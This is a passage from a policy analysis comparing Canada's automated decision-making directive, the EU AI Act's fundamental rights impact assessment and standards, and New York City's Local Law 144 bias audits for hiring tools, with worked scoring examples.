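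The November 2024 proposal would strengthen the directive in some ways and weaken it in others. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which officials overrode the system, and use them to correct problems. Ways to challenge a decision would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". Departments could no longer publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert, an option in the 2023 text. But the proposal also deletes the section on the consequences of non-compliance and the duty to release government-owned source code, which had exceptions for secrecy.

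### Systems outside the directive

The directive covers only systems that make or support an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive therefore doesn't cover a program that helps officials word their emails. It also excludes systems from before April 2020 and systems in test environments. The 2024 proposal closes a possible loophole by counting a trial version as "in production" if its output affects real clients.

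The 2023 text excludes seven offices that report to Parliament, including those of the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The proposal drops this list and encourages bodies not bound by the rules to follow them as good practice.

It is less clear whether the directive covers national security systems. The 2021 version stated that it did not, and cited the government's wider policy on digital services as the source of this exception. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but the directive still applies only to institutions covered by that policy. The deletion alone does not show that an intelligence agency now has to complete an AIA.

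### The record of use

Departments publish their results on the government's open data portal, so outsiders can see how a system scored. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a tool that sorts work on Employment Insurance files has 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The listed duties match the 2023 text, so the maximums were presumably 126 and 46. That gives a risk score of 24% and a mitigation score of 63%, which is too low for the discount. The tool is at Level I and needs no peer review, but three more risk points would have put it at Level II, which requires one.

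This is much more than anyone outside a company can learn from ALTAI. An overall picture is harder to get because the AIA page does not give the number of published assessments or the share at each level. Under the 2024 proposal, the Secretariat would publish an annual summary of what departments report.

There is also little public evidence on how complete the answers are. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has written a guide to "improve the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses", which suggests that its staff saw problems with both, but its description of the guide includes no findings. In slides for the third review, the Secretariat referred to "critical gaps" and "blind spots" in the directive itself. World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has followed the AIA's revisions, reports that the team in charge calls the AIA a work in progress.

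Until the fourth review, the published directive required peer reviewers to examine the system, but not the department's answers about it. The proposal adds the AIA and its supporting documents to the review, which would give an outsider a reason to question a doubtful answer, though not at Level I. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), its response to the consultation, the advocacy group AIGS Canada asked for more: continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A department writing one for the disability benefit system would have to explain why claimants with rare conditions were safe from wrongful refusals, which its audit trail would not show.

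## The fundamental rights impact assessment: from checklist question to legal duty

ALTAI recommended a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) but did not require one. The Commission left the FRIA out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Parliament added a demanding version in 2023, and the final law of 2024 kept a weaker one. Under Article 27 of the Act, some deployers of high-risk systems will have to carry out the assessment from 2 December 2027.

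The idea of a fundamental rights impact assessment is older than ALTAI. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for researchers seeking EU funding, traces it to the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Lawmakers could have taken the idea from those principles, so the similarity between ALTAI and Article 27 does not show that the HLEG's work led to the legal duty.

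### The four texts

| | ALTAI, 2020 | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Article 27, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Nobody; advice to all users of the list | Nobody | Almost all deployers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| What they examine | Sample questions on several rights | No FRIA | Effects on rights, vulnerable groups and the environment, with a plan to reduce harm | Use of the system, people affected, risks to them, human oversight, response to harm |
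| Consultation of affected people | Not required | No FRIA | Required as far as possible, except for smaller firms | Optional |
| Who receives the result | Nobody | No FRIA | Deployers notify the supervisory authority while assessing | The market surveillance authority gets the completed template |
| Publication | Not required | No FRIA | Summary, from public authorities and the largest online platforms | Summary, from public authorities, with exceptions |

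The Commission's proposal gave providers most of the work on risk. Deployers had to use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment the GDPR already required, but they had no duty to examine effects on other rights. This was a gap, because much of the harm depends on how the deployer uses a system. For example, the developer of software that flags suspicious benefit claims can't know whether a city will phone the claimants or stop their payments.

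Parliament added the assessment in its Article 29a, as Mantelero (2024) explains in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. The article covered every high-risk use except critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. Deployers had to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected and give bodies such as equality and consumer protection agencies six weeks to respond. They also needed a detailed plan for reducing the harms they had found. A deployer that could not produce one had to refrain from using the system and inform the authority.

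That last rule was stricter than anything in ALTAI, but it is missing from the final law. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page sets out what a deployer must describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account;
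- how it will put human oversight into practice;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and how people can complain.

Parliament's plan was meant to reduce harm in advance, whereas the last item on this list covers measures to take once a risk has materialised. A city could answer it by writing that it will restore wrongly stopped benefits within a month of a complaint, which would not make wrongful stops any less likely. Other articles of the Act do require prevention, mostly from the provider, but the deployer's own assessment no longer requires it.

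The scope of the duty also shrank. A public hospital that uses high-risk AI software to rank job applicants must do a FRIA, but a private company using the same software does not have to. A bank must assess the system that scores its borrowers, but not the one that ranks its job applicants, unless it counts as a provider of public services. The credit-scoring duty does not cover systems for detecting financial fraud.

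Consultation moved to the preamble, which states that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate. Article 27 itself does not require deployers to consult anyone.

The final text is stronger than Parliament's in one respect. Paragraph 3, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page, requires the deployer to send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Parliament's version required deployers to notify the authority that an assessment was under way, which would have given it less information. Some deployers may be exempt from this duty if an authority has allowed a system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

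The penalty for a deployer that skips a FRIA is less clear, because it depends on what each member state decides. The 2024 text sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of a list of articles. That list includes the deployers' general duties in Article 26 but not the FRIA duty in Article 27.

### Who can read the result

In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) call the FRIA a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form. They worry that it will feed a "tick box culture" and criticise the lack of provisions for public access.

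This criticism is fully justified for banks and insurers, which don't have to publish anything. Public authorities, however, must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database when they register their use of a high-risk system. The summary can be short, and the public can't see it if the system is used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control.

One of Russo Botero and Scott's cases shows why that exception matters. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a protocol called RisCanvi, in which staff record information about a prisoner and an algorithm turns it into a risk level. The short version uses about 10 risk factors and the full version about 40. The results inform decisions on parole, temporary release and transfers. For years the authorities did not tell prisoners about the assessment or its consequences, and journalists had to uncover the details. Outside audits,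 some using limited samples, found that the system tended to overstate the risk of reoffending and was harsher on people with mental health problems or addictions.

A FRIA could have made the prison service write down who was at risk, and an authority could have read it. But prisoners would probably still have learned nothing from it, because a system like RisCanvi would fall under the law enforcement exception.

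### Who wanted the changes

Parliament brought the FRIA into the negotiations, as neither the Commission's proposal nor the position that member states' governments agreed in the Council in December 2022 contained one. It is much less clear who weakened the FRIA. Mantelero attributes its narrower scope to pressure from the other institutions. That is plausible, since Parliament had little reason to cut back its own article and the Council had not wanted a FRIA. But he designs FRIA methods and favours a broad duty, and his is one account of private talks.

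Comparing the texts doesn't show who had the six-week consultation and the rule about refraining from use removed. The Council may have objected to both. Parliament's negotiators may also have given them up to save the rest of the article or to win something elsewhere in the law. The comparison also doesn't show why banks and insurers remained covered when private employers did not.

### The template

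Article 27 requires the AI Office, the Commission department that helps implement the Act, to write the questionnaire. The Office published a draft on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer for a trial of the template on one of their own systems.

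The draft's questions follow the structure of the list in Article 27. A separate explanatory notice explains which deployers need to do a FRIA, when they should do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer it as an automated online tool.

The wording of the questions will matter a great deal because Article 27 is so brief. Deployers must describe "specific risks of harm", but the article has no list of rights and no scale for how likely or serious a harm is. With a loosely worded template, a bank could write only two sentences about bias. If it had to consider each relevant right in the EU's Charter, it would also have to consider, for example, whether a refused applicant has an effective way to challenge the decision, a right that ALTAI's sample questions left out. Rijo (2026), in *Commission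 rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, notes that Mantelero's advice for researchers gives examples of AI affecting rights under 35 of the Charter's articles.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, more than three months before a draft template existed, but the 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed it. The amendment appears not to have changed the substance of Article 27. In its November announcement, the Commission describes the same elements to assess, the same notification to the authority and the same legal basis for the template as in the 2024 text.

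### What organisations assess now

Many deployers already assess one right, the protection of personal data. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment where the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and this assessment is supposed to consider other rights too. If it already meets some of the deployer's obligations under Article 27, the deployer can build on it with a complementary FRIA.

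This avoids duplication, but it could also leave the FRIA as an appendix to a privacy document. According to Rijo, Mantelero warns in a note for researchers that organisations pay limited attention to rights other than data protection in these assessments, and that justifying a decision in data protection terms "largely obscures" the reasoning about those other rights. A bank's privacy team will check whether the bank may lawfully use an applicant's payment history and how long it keeps the file. The team is less likely to ask how being refused a car loan affects a family in a town without buses.

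The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which contributed to the template, has studied the problem by interviewing people who develop, sell and use AI. Its report, summarised in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026), examines the difficulties of using AI in education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits. It also covers how to define AI and which systems count as high-risk. These definitions determine whether a FRIA is done at all, since a deployer that concludes its system is not high-risk will not carry one out.

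Interviews suit this subject because a completed form would not show what the people filling it in had misunderstood or left out, but interviews can't establish how common a problem is. The five areas also fit Article 27 imperfectly. None is banking or insurance, the two industries in which private firms most clearly have to do a FRIA, and most private employers will not need one.

### Whether to score rights

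A deployer that has found risks to several rights has to decide which risks matter most and whether it has done enough about them. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has a tool, FRIAct, that scores the severity and probability of harm for each right. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, describes free software from the Catalan data protection authority in which deployers rate four risk indicators for each right affected.

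Scores have practical advantages. A bank with forty AI systems and a small legal team can use them to decide where to start. It can also record how much it expects a safeguard to help by giving a score for before and after. An inspector can challenge a specific number more easily than a page of general assurances.

The objection is that harms to different rights can't be measured on a single scale. Mantelero accepts rating the risk to each right but rejects trading one right off against another. In the version of his method for researchers, as Rijo describes it, the assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and doesn't turn the ratings into numbers or average them. Each rating depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to remedy.

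A hypothetical bank wants to use AI to screen loan applications. The system often refuses recent immigrants who could repay, because they have short credit histories. It also holds a lot of personal data, and its refusal letters are confusing. For each right, the bank scores the probability and severity of harm from 1 to 4, multiplies the two scores, and then adds up the results for all the rights. The bank can afford only one of two plans. Plan A would improve data security and rewrite the letters. Plan B would have a loan officer review every refusal of someone with a short credit history.

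| Right | Now | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Data protection | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Consumer protection | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| **Total** | **27** | **17** | **19** |

Plan A has the lower total, so the bank chooses it. The immigrants are as badly off as before, but the total doesn't show this because everyone else is better off. Canada's mitigation discount has a similar weakness.

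The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. A severity of 4 means only that the harm is worse than a 3, not that it is a third worse. The bank could just as well have numbered the four severity levels 1, 2, 4 and 8, which keeps them in the same order. Plan B would then win, because plan A would total 24 + 4 + 2 = 30 and plan B 8 + 12 + 6 = 26.

Now suppose the bank rates the risk to each right separately. The risk to non-discrimination is "very high", and plan A leaves it there however much the letters improve. Plan B lowers it but leaves the risk to data protection at "high". Neither plan is enough on its own, so the bank has to pay for both, change the system, or explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. An inspector who reads the assessment can immediately see which group is still exposed.

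But assessing the rights separately does not resolve conflicts between them. To find out whether its system treats immigrants unfairly, the bank may need data on where applicants come from, and collecting it intrudes on their privacy. The bank cannot work out how much of this data to collect from a four-level rating for each right.

EU law handles such conflicts through the Charter, which requires any limit on a right to respect the essence of that right and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The bank would have to explain why it needs the data, whether a smaller sample would do, and who could see it. Courts also weigh rights against each other in this way, but they give reasons that the losing side can contest, whereas a total of 17 is hard to contest.

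Russo Botero and Scott would go further by including affected groups and outside experts in the discussion, rather than relying only on a closed questionnaire. They want deployers to address the concerns people raise, justify their decisions, and always be able to refuse deployment if the system crosses a red line or the harm to rights is disproportionate. They admit that this costs more money. Including these people would also help because somebody has to choose the ratings, whether they are numbers or levels. The people who rated the Norwegian recommender with ALTAI could not agree on its fairness, and a bank's own staff may easily agree that a risk to other people is "medium".

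Article 27 doesn't require either method. Unless the final template requires one, the bank can add up its scores, choose plan A and send the authority a completed form. Discrimination law would still apply to the refusals, but Article 27 gives an immigrant who wants to challenge one under that law no right to see the assessment.

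## New York City's hiring law: non-discrimination measured as a ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since 5 July 2023, requires employers that screen job applicants with certain kinds of software to publish figures comparing how men, women and different racial groups fare. Private firms that carry out a FRIA in the EU don't have to publish anything. Under the New York law, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website and notified candidates.

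The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. A comment from NYU Langone Health on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page shows why employers want such tools. The hospital group received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in one year, about 29 for each job.

### From the first bill to the law

Council members introduced the first bill, Int. 1894, on 27 February 2020. It would have made companies that sell hiring tools audit them every year, according to Proskauer's *Mandatory Bias Audits and Special Notices to Job Candidates*. The table compares the bill with New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) and with the final rules in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

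| | First bill, 2020 | Law, 2021 | Rules, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Sellers of tools | Employers and employment agencies that use tools | As in the law |
| Tools covered | Systems that filter candidates to establish a preferred one | Tools whose output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement | Tools whose output is the only factor, the heaviest factor, or overrules other factors |
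| Decisions covered | Hiring, pay and other terms of employment | Hiring and promotion | As in the law |
| Groups tested | All groups protected by the city's discrimination law | At least sex and race or ethnicity | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them |
| Auditor | Not specified | Independent | Independent, with no job or financial interest at the employer or vendor |
| Who sees the results | The buyer | The public | The public, including the number of applicants in each group |
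| Notice to candidates | Within 30 days of screening | At least 10 business days before use | As in the law; a notice on the employer's website is enough |

The law closed a large gap in the bill, which put the duty on sellers. In *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, Schwarz (2020) objected for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) that this would miss tools already in use and tools that employers built themselves. Amazon, for example, built its own recruitment software, since abandoned, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Schwarz also wanted independent auditors and public results, and the law requires both.

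Critics of the bill probably influenced the new definition of a tool as well. S.T.O.P.'s *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), a letter from 12 civil rights and labour groups, proposed covering anything that helps "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions by producing "scores, predictions, classifications, or some recommended action(s)". The law covers tools that issue "a score, classification, or recommendation" and "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The wording is close, but the groups had not asked for "substantially".

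The biggest loss was in the range of groups tested. The CDIA (2020), a trade association for credit bureaus and background-check companies, opposed the bill, arguing that employers would have to collect data on every applicant's disability, sexual orientation, citizenship, reproductive health decisions and much else. The law requires tests only for sex and race or ethnicity, the categories in a form that employers already file with the federal government. The law also omits the bill's phrase "help to decide", which the CDIA had complained was too broad.

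Like the CDIA, the computer scientist Manish Raghavan saw a problem with testing for everything. In *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), he called the bill a step in the right direction but pointed out that an auditor can't test for traits on which nobody has data, and that applicants may not want to reveal them. The council could have narrowed the list because of either argument, but the letters and the final text don't show which one persuaded it.

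Some critics still thought the audit was worse than nothing. In S.T.O.P.'s *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, labour and civil society groups called it a "rubber stamp" and asked for a complete moratorium on the tools. The council passed the bill 38 to 4, by CDIA's count, and the mayor let it become law without signing it.

### How the rules narrowed the definition

The council had not defined "substantially assist or replace". The employers' lawyers Freedberg, Ray and Paretti warned in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools* that it might be infeasible to keep using a "broad swath" of hiring software. DCWP's definition covers only tools whose output an employer relies on alone, weights more than any other criterion, or uses to overrule conclusions reached by other means.

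Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by weighting a software score at 30%, a recruiter's reading of the CV at 35% and a writing test at 35%. The law does not cover the software, even if low scores cause hundreds of rejections. It would cover the software if the weights were 40%, 30% and 30%, because the score would then count for more than either of the other criteria. Few recruiters write down such weights, so an employer can often describe its process in a way that avoids the audit.

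DCWP also gave machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics and artificial intelligence a single definition, as techniques in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs, their importance or other parameters. A points system that the personnel department wrote by hand therefore falls outside the law, even if it rejects many applicants.

Some commenters wanted an even narrower law. On DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* page, one asked in October 2022 for the terms "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" to be removed, and Mike Fetzer repeated the request in January 2023. DCWP kept both terms, but its joint definition partly met their request. NYU Langone asked DCWP to consider exempting healthcare, but DCWP did not exempt it.

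In its comments on the first draft, the NYCLU (2022) argued that DCWP would "stymie the law's mandate and intent" by narrowing its scope. At the hearing on the second draft in January 2023, seven of the ten speakers called DCWP's reading of the law too narrow, according to HR Brew's *NYC's bill to regulate automated hiring software faces challenges* (2023). Council member Selvena Brooks-Powers objected that people always play some role in hiring. Her point applies best to the test of relying on the output alone, and less well to the other two, which allow for human involvement. At the same hearing, the payroll company ADP welcomed the greater certainty (transcript in DCWP, 2023).

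It is hard to say who caused the narrowing. Proskauer's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* shows that DCWP narrowed the law's wording in its first draft, of September 2022, so the comments on that draft can't explain the first step. DCWP says that comments led to its second draft, of December 2022, which changed the definition "to ensure greater focus". The law firm Seyfarth counts its own comments among those that shaped the second draft, though it has a business incentive to claim influence. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, who interviewed people working under the law, blame industry lobbying for the narrower definition.

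In the final rules, DCWP widened the definition slightly by dropping the second draft's condition about cross-validation, which means checking a model against data held back from its training. A vendor could no longer exempt its tool from the law by skipping that check.

### The impact ratio

The law requires a test of "disparate impact", a difference in outcomes between groups that can arise without any intention to discriminate. DCWP turned this into a calculation. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares it with the rate of the group that does best:

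impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42. The men's impact ratio is 1.00 and the women's is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, so a woman's chance of being selected is 70% of a man's. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women and Asian men. The combinations matter because a tool can select women and Black applicants at high rates overall but still reject most Black women.

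Many tools score each applicant and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the formula. If 60% of men and 40% of women score above the median, the women's ratio is 0.67.

This version ignores how far above the median people score. If half the men and half the women score above a median of 70, the ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if the men in the top half all score over 90 and the women in the top half score between 71 and 75. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would then interview no women. Holistic AI, an auditing company, raised a related problem in its comments to DCWP, where it said that scores bunched around two values can make the measure misleading.

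### No passing mark

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law creates no obligations when an audit finds a disparity. An employer whose audit gives an impact ratio of 0.70, or even 0.10, can publish the result and keep using the tool. The rules attach no consequence to the impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women in one of DCWP's own worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit".

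Before the law passed, Cahn (2020), in *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, warned the council that a company could discover bias in its product and still sell it freely. He wanted a ban on any tool with reported evidence of bias in the past year, but the law does not include one.

US employment guidance does have a benchmark, the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, that suggests the selection method may be discriminatory. The women's ratio in the example is 0.70, and the tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.80. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit. Raghavan explains that a ratio below 0.80 isn't necessarily discrimination but can be a basis for a lawsuit. The 12 groups add that federal agencies also use tests of statistical significance, and that courts have refused to adopt any single arithmetic measure.

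A ratio is also only the first step in a discrimination case. Guidance from the EEOC, the federal equal employment agency, treats a tool's validity as a separate stage, so an employer with a low ratio may be able to show that its test measures something the job requires. That is a good reason not to ban every tool below 0.80, but it doesn't explain why the city asks for no justification. Enforcement has weakened elsewhere too. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the current US administration has told federal agencies to give disparate impact a lower priority, though people can still bring such claims under federal, state and local law.

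### Protections missing from the audit

The rules don't require audits to test for age or disability bias. Under the law, an audit is "not limited to" the required categories, so an auditor may add age, but an employer has little reason to pay for it. Disability is harder to test for. In a letter to the council, the Center for Democracy & Technology and 19 other groups argued that statistics can't capture the range of disabilities or people's different experiences of the same one (CDT, 2021). They wanted vendors to explain how they had designed their tools to avoid bias that an audit would miss, but the law doesn't require this.

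The rules don't require the auditor to check whether a tool finds good employees. A tool that picks applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1.00 if enough people applied. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Stoyanovich (2020) had asked for evidence that a tool performs better than a coin flip and relies on factors that matter for the job.

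Raghavan wanted auditors to report whether a tool is less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 in each group would do the job well. The tool selects 50 from each group, including 45 of the capable men but only 25 of the capable women. The impact ratio is 1.00 because the selection rates are equal, yet the tool rejects half of the capable women and a tenth of the capable men.

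Local Law 144 requires the notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". DCWP's rules require the employer to explain how to make such a request, if an alternative is available, but not to offer one. The disability groups had asked for an effective alternative, with no penalty for using it. Someone whose speech impairment confuses a video-interview tool may still have a right to accommodation, but under disability law rather than Local Law 144.

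An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In DCWP's example of a CV-screening tool, the auditor could leave out all 41 Native American and Alaska Native applicants. The summary must still include their number and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

The opposite problem is more serious. DCWP's "culture fit" example has 168 applicants, four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. That is 2.4%, so the auditor can't exclude them. Three of the four scored above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. Because one person's score can change the ratio this much, it provides almost no information about the tool.

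**Individual redress.** A rejected applicant learns neither their score nor the reason for the rejection. The notice lists the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, and applicants can ask in writing what kind of data it uses and where the data comes from. The 12 groups wanted applicants to have a right to sue over biased tools, and warned that without one the law would be "little more than a dead letter". The council didn't create that right, but it preserved people's right to sue under other laws. Fines go to the city. They are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Using one unaudited tool for a month could cost up to $44,000, which is a much heavier penalty for a restaurant than for a bank.

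### Whose applicants the ratio describes

An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many users of the same tool, but only if the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling makes audits cheaper and samples larger, but it can also hide what happens at one company.

For example, a tool might select 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, a ratio of 0.50. If the vendor adds figures from its other clients, where the tool selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the pooled rates are 51% and 48%, and the published ratio is 0.94. The good results elsewhere offset the bad one, much as good records can offset risk in Canada's score. The 12 groups had told the council in 2020 that disparate impact has to be measured among the applicants for a particular job, which requires data from the employer.

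Auditors also have a lot of freedom in other respects. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect beyond the required figures, or how to interpret that evidence. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

### Evidence from practice

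Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the audit reports and notices the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside DCWP's narrow definition, so the definition itself may explain some of the missing audits. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, a condition the researchers call "null compliance". Without a register of which employers use which software, nobody can calculate a compliance rate.

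Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may treat groups that evenly, or vendors may have adjusted them to reach the benchmark. But an employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool, or decide that the law doesn't cover it, and publish nothing. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list data requirements and data reliability among the challenges they met in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring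 systems*. They studied published audits and built software to carry out new ones, and they work for the auditing firm Eticas, so they have a commercial interest in the law's success.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This doesn't mean that half of the companies broke the law, because the violations are only potential and one company may account for several. The gap is still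 strong evidence that DCWP's checks were missing potential violations.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants in those cases are often unaware of the tools, so they are unlikely to complain. A system that depends on disclosure and complaints will mostly catch employers that disclosed something but got it wrong.

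DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. In December 2025 a council committee passed a bill for a study of how such tools affect employees, according to tldrgov's *Committee on Civil Service and Labor* (2025). In January 2026 DLA Piper was advising employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Better inspections would help with employers that hide a covered tool, but not with employers whose tools fall outside DCWP's definition.

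### The case for a narrow number

Stoyanovich supported the bill, with reservations, partly because audits based on uniform public criteria would let employers compare tools and test vendors' claims before buying. The ratio partly achieves this. Everyone calculates it the same way, and the employer must publish the number of applicants and the rates behind it, so a journalist or a competitor can check the arithmetic, which they can't do with an ALTAI chart. But the ratio is a limited basis for comparison because two tools may have screened very different applicants for very different jobs.

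Defenders of the software also argue that the alternative is worse. One commenter told DCWP that a recruiter typically scans a CV for ten seconds and decides on gut feeling, leaving no record that anyone could audit. The CDIA had likewise complained that the bill ignored unconscious human bias. They have a point, but it is a reason to measure the recruiters too. A tool with a ratio of 0.70 would be better than recruiters with a ratio of 0.50 and worse than recruiters with a ratio of 0.90. The law does not require a ratio for the recruiters, so an employer can replace them with a tool without finding out whether the tool is better or worse.

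A published ratio may be most useful in court. OnLabor argues that it is notoriously hard to hold an employer liable for a biased algorithm without documents showing what the employer knew, whether it tested other tools and whether less biased ones were available. Records from a bias audit could help supply that evidence. A woman rejected by the tool in the example could point to the 0.70 on the employer's website and ask why the employer kept using the tool. She could do this only if the employer had decided that the law applied to it.

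## The AI Act's technical standards: what they cover

The AI Act contains no figure like New York's impact ratio. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives neither the level nor a way to measure it. Harmonised standards are supposed to give providers of high-risk systems this detail. Providers gain the presumption of conformity by following a standard cited in the Official Journal. By late 2026, the Journal had cited only one of the standards the Commission requested for the Act, and that one covers a provider's procedures, not how well its systems work.

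### What the Commission requested

The European Commission first requested standards in May 2023 and replaced the request once the Act was law. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. Eight support the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15. The other two cover the provider's quality management system (Article 17) and conformity assessment (Article 43). Technical documentation (Article 11) gets no standard of its own, so the other standards have to cover it.

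The table matches the HLEG's seven requirements with the articles and the draft standards. The match is approximate because the HLEG's headings overlap and risk management under Article 9 applies to several of them. The draft numbers come from *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The status comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research page updated on 21 October 2026.

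| HLEG requirement | Articles | Standards | Status, late 2026 | Not among the ten areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft; German comment period ended 7 October | People's freedom to make informed decisions of their own |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | prEN 18228, risk management; prEN 18282, cybersecurity; a draft on accuracy and robustness | In development | |
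| Privacy and data governance | 10 | prEN 18284, quality and governance of datasets | In development | Privacy in general, which the GDPR covers |
| Transparency | 11, 12, 13 | prEN 18229-1, logging; prEN 18229-2, transparency | In development | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | prEN 18283, managing bias | In development | Accessibility; involving those with a stake in the system |
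| Societal and environmental well-being | None | None requested | | The whole requirement |
| Accountability | 17, 43 | EN 18286, quality management; prEN 18285, conformity assessment | EN 18286 cited in October; prEN 18285 in development | Redress |

The draft on accuracy and robustness is hard to trace. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was numbered prEN 18229-2 in January 2026, but by July that number was used for the draft on transparency. The Luxembourg data sheet has no separate entry for robustness, but it names only 17 of the 35 standards and reports JTC 21 was developing. The draft has therefore probably been renumbered, as the one on human oversight was.

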